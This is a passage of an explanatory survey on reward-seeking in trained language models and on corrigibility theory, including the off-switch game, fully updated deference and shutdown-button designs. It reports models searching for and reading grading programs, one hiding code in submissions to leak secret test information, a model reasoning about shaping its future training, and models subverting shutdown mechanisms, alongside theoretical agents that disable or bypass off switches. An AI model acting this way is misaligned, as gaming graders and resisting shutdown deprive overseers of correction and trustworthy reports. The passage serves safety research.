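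A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that in each environment a model starts with a 20% chance of using a habit that works only there, and a 0.01% chance of working out what the grader wants. Both strategies always earn full reward. Each unit of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by e, about 2.7, and there are 10 units in total.

With one environment, both strategies get all 10 units, so the habit stays 2,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. With ten environments, each habit gets one unit. If reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments, it gets all ten and becomes about four times as likely as each habit. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rarer.

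Real training is messier, but researchers can measure some of the same forces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution:

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here z is how strongly a response shows some trait, and w is how much training increases that kind of response, scaled to average 1. The covariance measures selection, in which a trait spreads if responses that show it tend to earn more reward. The other term covers changes in the trait itself from one version of the model to the next. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the researchers held the traits fixed so that only selection could act. They found that the initial correlation between a feature inside the model and reward was associated with whether the feature became stronger or weaker, but not reliably with how much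 it changed.

Training in varied environments favours strategies that carry over between them. Seeking reward is one such strategy, and working out what the user wants is another, as long as graders reward it. When a grader makes mistakes, a model that follows the user loses reward that a model following the grader would get. Adding more environments with careless graders could therefore strengthen reward-seeking, while better graders would at least remove the penalty for helping the user.

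### Inferring what the grader wants, or acting to find out

In the experiments with documents, the researchers gave the models the beliefs they used, so the results show that some models act on what they think a grader wants, but not that they will run tests to find out. In one case from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number. The model inferred what would be rewarded from a stray block of data that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers, and it answered 4.

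A model may make such inferences without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Awareness alone doesn't show that the model was trying to please the grader.

There is also evidence that models act to find out what gets rewarded. Versions of o3 from the same training run searched for the grading program and opened it in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. The model was probing software instead of a person, and it learned how to pass them.

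None of these models ran the experiment that Cohen and colleagues describe. Their agent tests whether the signal itself is what matters, while a model that reads the grading program learns what the signal will be. The language models' behaviour seems more like that of a student hunting for the answer key. It can still defeat the purpose of the reward, and it doesn't require the model to consider what its reward stands for.

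A model can also reason about how a reward will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this in transcripts of ordinary tests. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes chose an action by considering what kind of agent to be. It did this unprompted, in test environments that didn't mention training.

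In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. A model could use the same reasoning to protect goals they don't share, by behaving well in training only to avoid being changed. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and other reasoning about oversight during reinforcement learning, but they don't have a record of the training run to confirm this. They urge developers to publicly disclose any such reasoning they find while training a model.

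## Whether an uncertain agent keeps deferring to people

If an agent has learned the wrong thing, people need to be able to stop it. *Deference* means letting a person correct, stop or overrule the agent. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. Some researchers hope that an agent unsure of what people want will defer without a special rule, because a person reaching for the off switch gives it evidence about what they want.

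Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a small model. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent's aim is the person's reward, which only the person knows. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person and has three options:

| What the agent does | What happens next | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | The person can't intervene | U |
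| Switches itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Announces its plan and waits | The person allows the action or switches the agent off | U or 0 |

Suppose the file assistant is about to permanently delete a folder. Deleting it is worth 10 if the owner wants it gone and −8 if they want to keep it, and the two are equally likely. Deleting it immediately is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits for the owner to decide, and the owner always decides correctly, it deletes the folder only if the owner wants it gone, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

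Waiting is never worse than the other options if the person is rational, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The left side is the value of letting the person choose after seeing U, and the right side is the value of the agent's best choice without knowing U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning shows why free information never hurts. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might either help or do harm. Even if the assistant is 99% sure that the owner wants the folder gone, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.82.

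The agent also has to believe that the person's decision depends on U. If it treats the off switch as a random event, it can't learn anything from whether the person uses it. An owner who stopped the assistant at random half the time would reduce the value of the plan from 1 to 0.5, so the assistant would do better to act at once.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, in either direction. They allow 70% of the good deletions and 30% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

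$$0.5\times0.7\times10-0.5\times0.3\times8=2.3$$

This is still better than acting. With an error rate of e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which falls below 1 when e is more than 4/9, or about 44%. Above that rate, the assistant prefers to delete the folder without letting the owner intervene.

The assistant tolerates so many errors only because it knows so little. If p is its probability that the owner wants the folder gone, and p is high enough that acting beats switching off, the highest error rate it will accept is

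$$e^*=\frac{8(1-p)}{10p+8(1-p)}$$

When p is 0.9, the limit is about 8%, and when p is 0.99, it is 0.8%. Few people make the right decision more than 99% of the time, so an assistant that keeps learning will eventually have a reason to stop deferring to most people.

That isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also model people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, as in the noisy-choice formula. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

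$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The gain is larger when the agent is less certain and the person's decision depends more on the action's worth.

In simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so making the agent as unsure as possible is not a solution.

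An agent needs some uncertainty to keep deferring, though. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models an agent that estimates a person's reward from the preferences they report. If the person is only roughly rational, an agent that doesn't represent its own uncertainty may disable the off switch. Reward models that give each option a single score may carry the same risk, because a single score doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

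The person and the agent may also have different information. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will handle shutdown properly under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. An assistant that hasn't seen the email about tomorrow's tax audit may think its owner's sudden "stop" is a mistake.

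### Deference that ends when learning does

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information about U might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the assistant could learn for certain what the owner wants by reading their old emails, which reduces the reward by 1. If the owner errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 2.3, while the assistant can get 5 − 1 = 4 by blocking the switch, reading the emails and then deciding. The assistant starts out as unsure as before, but it no longer needs the owner to resolve its uncertainty.

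Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the general version of this problem *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange between him and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and helped develop the off-switch game. In the essay's example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch.

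That leaves two theories, red paperclips and yellow staples, at even odds. If the AI picks one, it expects half the possible reward, so it should let people switch it off if they would achieve more than half on their own. With a million theories left, people would have to achieve only a tiny fraction. But the AI could also resist being switched off, gather evidence until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it for nearly the full reward.

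If one of the AI's theories about the reward function is right, people lose control but get what they want. The danger is that none of them is right, in which case the AI learns everything its starting assumptions allow and settles on a wrong answer. It then judges the person's decisions by the wrong reward function, so even a perfectly rational person appears to make mistakes. Because the AI is nearly certain by then, it tolerates very few of them. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI would foresee this and resist shutdown from the start.

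Russell replies that the example works only if the designers gave zero probability to everything people actually want. With a broad prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior left out the true reward function, it might include one so close that pursuing it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Russell also sees no problem with an AI that resists shutdown just so it can keep observing, if that is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the off-switch game applies again and the AI should let people decide whether to switch it off.

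Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can write today would still be far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing, but that AI still wouldn't let people correct it.

The essay concludes that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. A broad prior makes that outcome less likely, but designers can't check that the prior includes everything people care about. An off switch that works even when the prior is wrong seems safer.

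### A faulty agent and its off switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how easily an ordinary programming error can remove an agent's reason to obey. In its example, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky route's value and tells the robot which route to take. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky route at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the good outcomes can make up.

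Carey then puts a shutdown button on the risky route and tries several designs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average the human can get |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| The robot is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but there is a way around the button | Goes around it | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
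| As above, but shutting down earns what carrying on would have earned, and the detour has a small cost | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but the detour brings a small gain | Goes around the button | Negative |

The last two rows use *utility indifference*, which is meant to make the robot neither seek nor avoid shutdown. Whether it works here depends on a trivial detail, such as whether the robot can reuse parts of the button.

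The theorem about waiting assumes that the agent's belief is correct, so these failures don't contradict it. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when that assumption fails. He recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and an agent designed to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it.

The problem is harder still for an agent that pursues its reward signal rather than the person's reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a general negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its set-up, an agent that shuts down earns 0 forever, while one that tampers earns more than twice the highest ordinary reward at every later step.

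### Noticing that the model is wrong

An agent might be able to detect that its model of a person is wrong and become more obedient. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. If people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers their preferences using a correct model of them does better than one that always obeys. It learns to follow only the good orders, so it can't have this advantage and also be fully obedient.

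A robot may defer too much or too little if its model is wrong about what people care about. In simulations, a robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still ended up doing as well as possible. A robot whose model left out relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a file assistant that knows about tidiness and disk space but not about legal duties will treat an order to keep old contracts as a mistake. This supports Russell's case for broad priors, since including irrelevant features seems safer than leaving out relevant ones.

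Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Their robot estimates a person's preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the ones that make the person's orders most probable. After a single order, it should nearly always agree with that order, because almost any sensible order is best under some set of preferences. The robot therefore obeys ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if it had seen no others. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

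Carey describes an error that this check can't catch. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts this perfectly. Once the trial period ends, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders even though its model passes the check.

### People who are still learning what they like

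A person's choices can also mislead an agent when the person is still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this as a game in which the person suggests one of several options, the robot decides which one they get, and only the person finds out how good it was.

In one strategy, *win-stay-lose-shift*, the person sticks with an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. A person using this strategy alone does poorly, because they abandon even the best option whenever it gives one bad result. But each suggestion reveals whether the last result was good, so the robot can keep a tally and explore as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without help.

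Someone who plays better alone can be harder to help. A person who uses Thompson sampling does better than the win-stay player in the long run, but their random choices hide much of what they have learned. The robot's help added 0.60 to this person's total reward, compared with 3.75 for the win-stay player. The best solo player did slightly worse with help, though they had little left to gain. Across all the strategies, the more a person's first five suggestions revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with help (correlation −0.82).

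A robot that wrongly assumes people already know their own tastes can do more harm than a robot with the right model does good. When the person usually chose whatever had worked best so far, the robot raised the reward by 2.13 with the right model and lowered it by 3.95 with the wrong one. For three of the five learning strategies, a robot with the wrong model estimated the person's tastes less accurately after five suggestions than before the first.

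This complicates the case for deference. In a version where the robot could either pick an option or let the person pick, it learned to try every option for the person, then let them choose while it watched, and then take over. That may be good for someone choosing between folder layouts, but an agent with this model of people would also have a reason to discount their early objections.

### Preferences or mistakes

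Suppose the owner never deletes old files. They may value the files, they may want them gone but always do the opposite of what they want, or they may have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality. It also proves that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

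More probing won't solve this problem, because people's answers are also behaviour. Besides the data, the agent needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. This matters for the off switch, because the same record of interruptions could come from a careful owner who dislikes the agent's plans or from a careless one whose interruptions mean nothing.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, supply such an assumption. Their assistant starts with a range of possible biases, such as a mistaken view of the problem, and keeps a belief about both the person's biases and their reward function. It mostly gives advice, such as "have you considered doing this?" It assumes that the person first thinks of an action, then switches to the suggested one with a probability given by the noisy-choice formula. That probability depends on how good each action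 looks to the person, which may differ from how good it is. If the person rejects advice that seemed good to the assistant, they may want something else or may have misjudged the advice. The assistant can learn which by choosing advice that people with different biases would react to differently.

De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated people planning a day trip or managing inventory. The assistant led to more reward than systems that first learned a reward function and then took over. Accounting for people's biases improved its results. A version that could also act on its own did even better but lost some of the safety guarantees. When the assistant only gives advice, the person makes the final decisions, so their control doesn't depend on the assistant staying uncertain. The assistant can still influence them through what it suggests.

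### Means mistaken for ends

An agent can also misread choices that are sensible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, her health is a *terminal* goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental* goal, which she pursues only as a means.

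To show how much harm this confusion can do, they use an environment with three states. The agent usually sits in a common state worth 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state worth −1, and from that a terminal goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. If the terminal goal is worth 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

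Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1. The full cycle then appears to earn 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 1 per step. The agent stays there forever and actually gets −1 per step, the worst average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing means and ends leads to this result if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

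They also show that the mistake arises when people comparing two short clips of behaviour consider what is likely to happen next, while standard reward learning assumes that they judge only what they see. If the clips are single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward of a state equals its long-run value, up to a constant. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

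The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave real environments to future work. The theorem still weakens Russell's reply about a nearly correct reward function. He defined "nearly correct" by the results people would get, but a function that is slightly wrong about one state can give terrible results. The mistake could also affect shutdown, because an agent that people want to shut down may learn to value the steps that lead to shutdown and keep taking them without ever shutting down.

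### Getting the message across in one action

An agent may also fail to defer because a person cannot make it understand in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One possible goal needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

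Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side and places the first one there. A robot that expects the human to act as if alone reasons that someone with the other goal would have placed a block there half the time. If its starting probability for the human's goal was b, it rises only to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b was 0.2, this is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and spoils the structure. Whenever b is below one third, the human cannot prevent this. Assuming the human is more rational doesn't help, because both block placements are perfectly rational for someone with the other goal.

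The proposed robot instead expects the human to anticipate how a simpler robot would respond. It infers that a human who wanted a block on top would put one there to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean that both belong at the side. In the limit of perfect rationality, the robot becomes certain after one action, whatever its starting belief.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result in games that meet two conditions. First, each goal must have its own signalling actions, none of which is also the best choice for another goal. Second, signalling must not reduce the human's reward. The paperclip game does not meet the second condition, because the human sometimes gives up reward to teach. When both conditions hold, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has.

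The method depends on people choosing their actions to signal their goal. If someone wants one block at the side and one on top, and places the side block first only because the order doesn't matter to them, the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal and misplaces the next block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to people's actions. They tested the robot only in the block game, without human participants. "Corrigible" here means that a person can steer the robot to any goal on its list, so the result doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about goals that the list leaves out.

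### When people can't compare the options

Reward learning usually requires people to pick one of two options, even if they can't say which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this can undermine an agent's deference to people. Suppose an agent's owner has to choose between a plan that protects their privacy and one that preserves family photos, and can't compare the two. They may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes one option in every pair is better will conclude that the owner makes mistakes, and may therefore see less reason to defer to them.

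In the off-switch example, if the assistant decided from such choices that the owner was wrong half the time, it would stop waiting for them, because half is above the 44% limit. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want agents to allow for *incomplete preferences*, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal either. In practice, people could answer "I can't compare these".

They propose a different remedy for shutdown itself. If the penalty for disobeying a shutdown instruction is finite, a valuable enough task can outweigh it. They therefore have the agent compare plans first by whether they obey the instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. No amount of task reward can then make up for disobedience. They call such preferences *non-Archimedean* because they lack the Archimedean property, which is that enough small amounts will always exceed a large one.

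Some language models already weigh allowing shutdown against finishing their tasks. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority.

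A strict ranking would keep the agent obedient even after it had learned everything it could, which uncertainty alone doesn't do. But designers would still have to make the agent recognise a shutdown instruction correctly, and Carey's robot that merged two actions would fail at that. The ranking also has to cover attempts to stop people from giving the instruction. Otherwise the agent could prevent the instruction without violating the ranking, as the robot that went around its button did.
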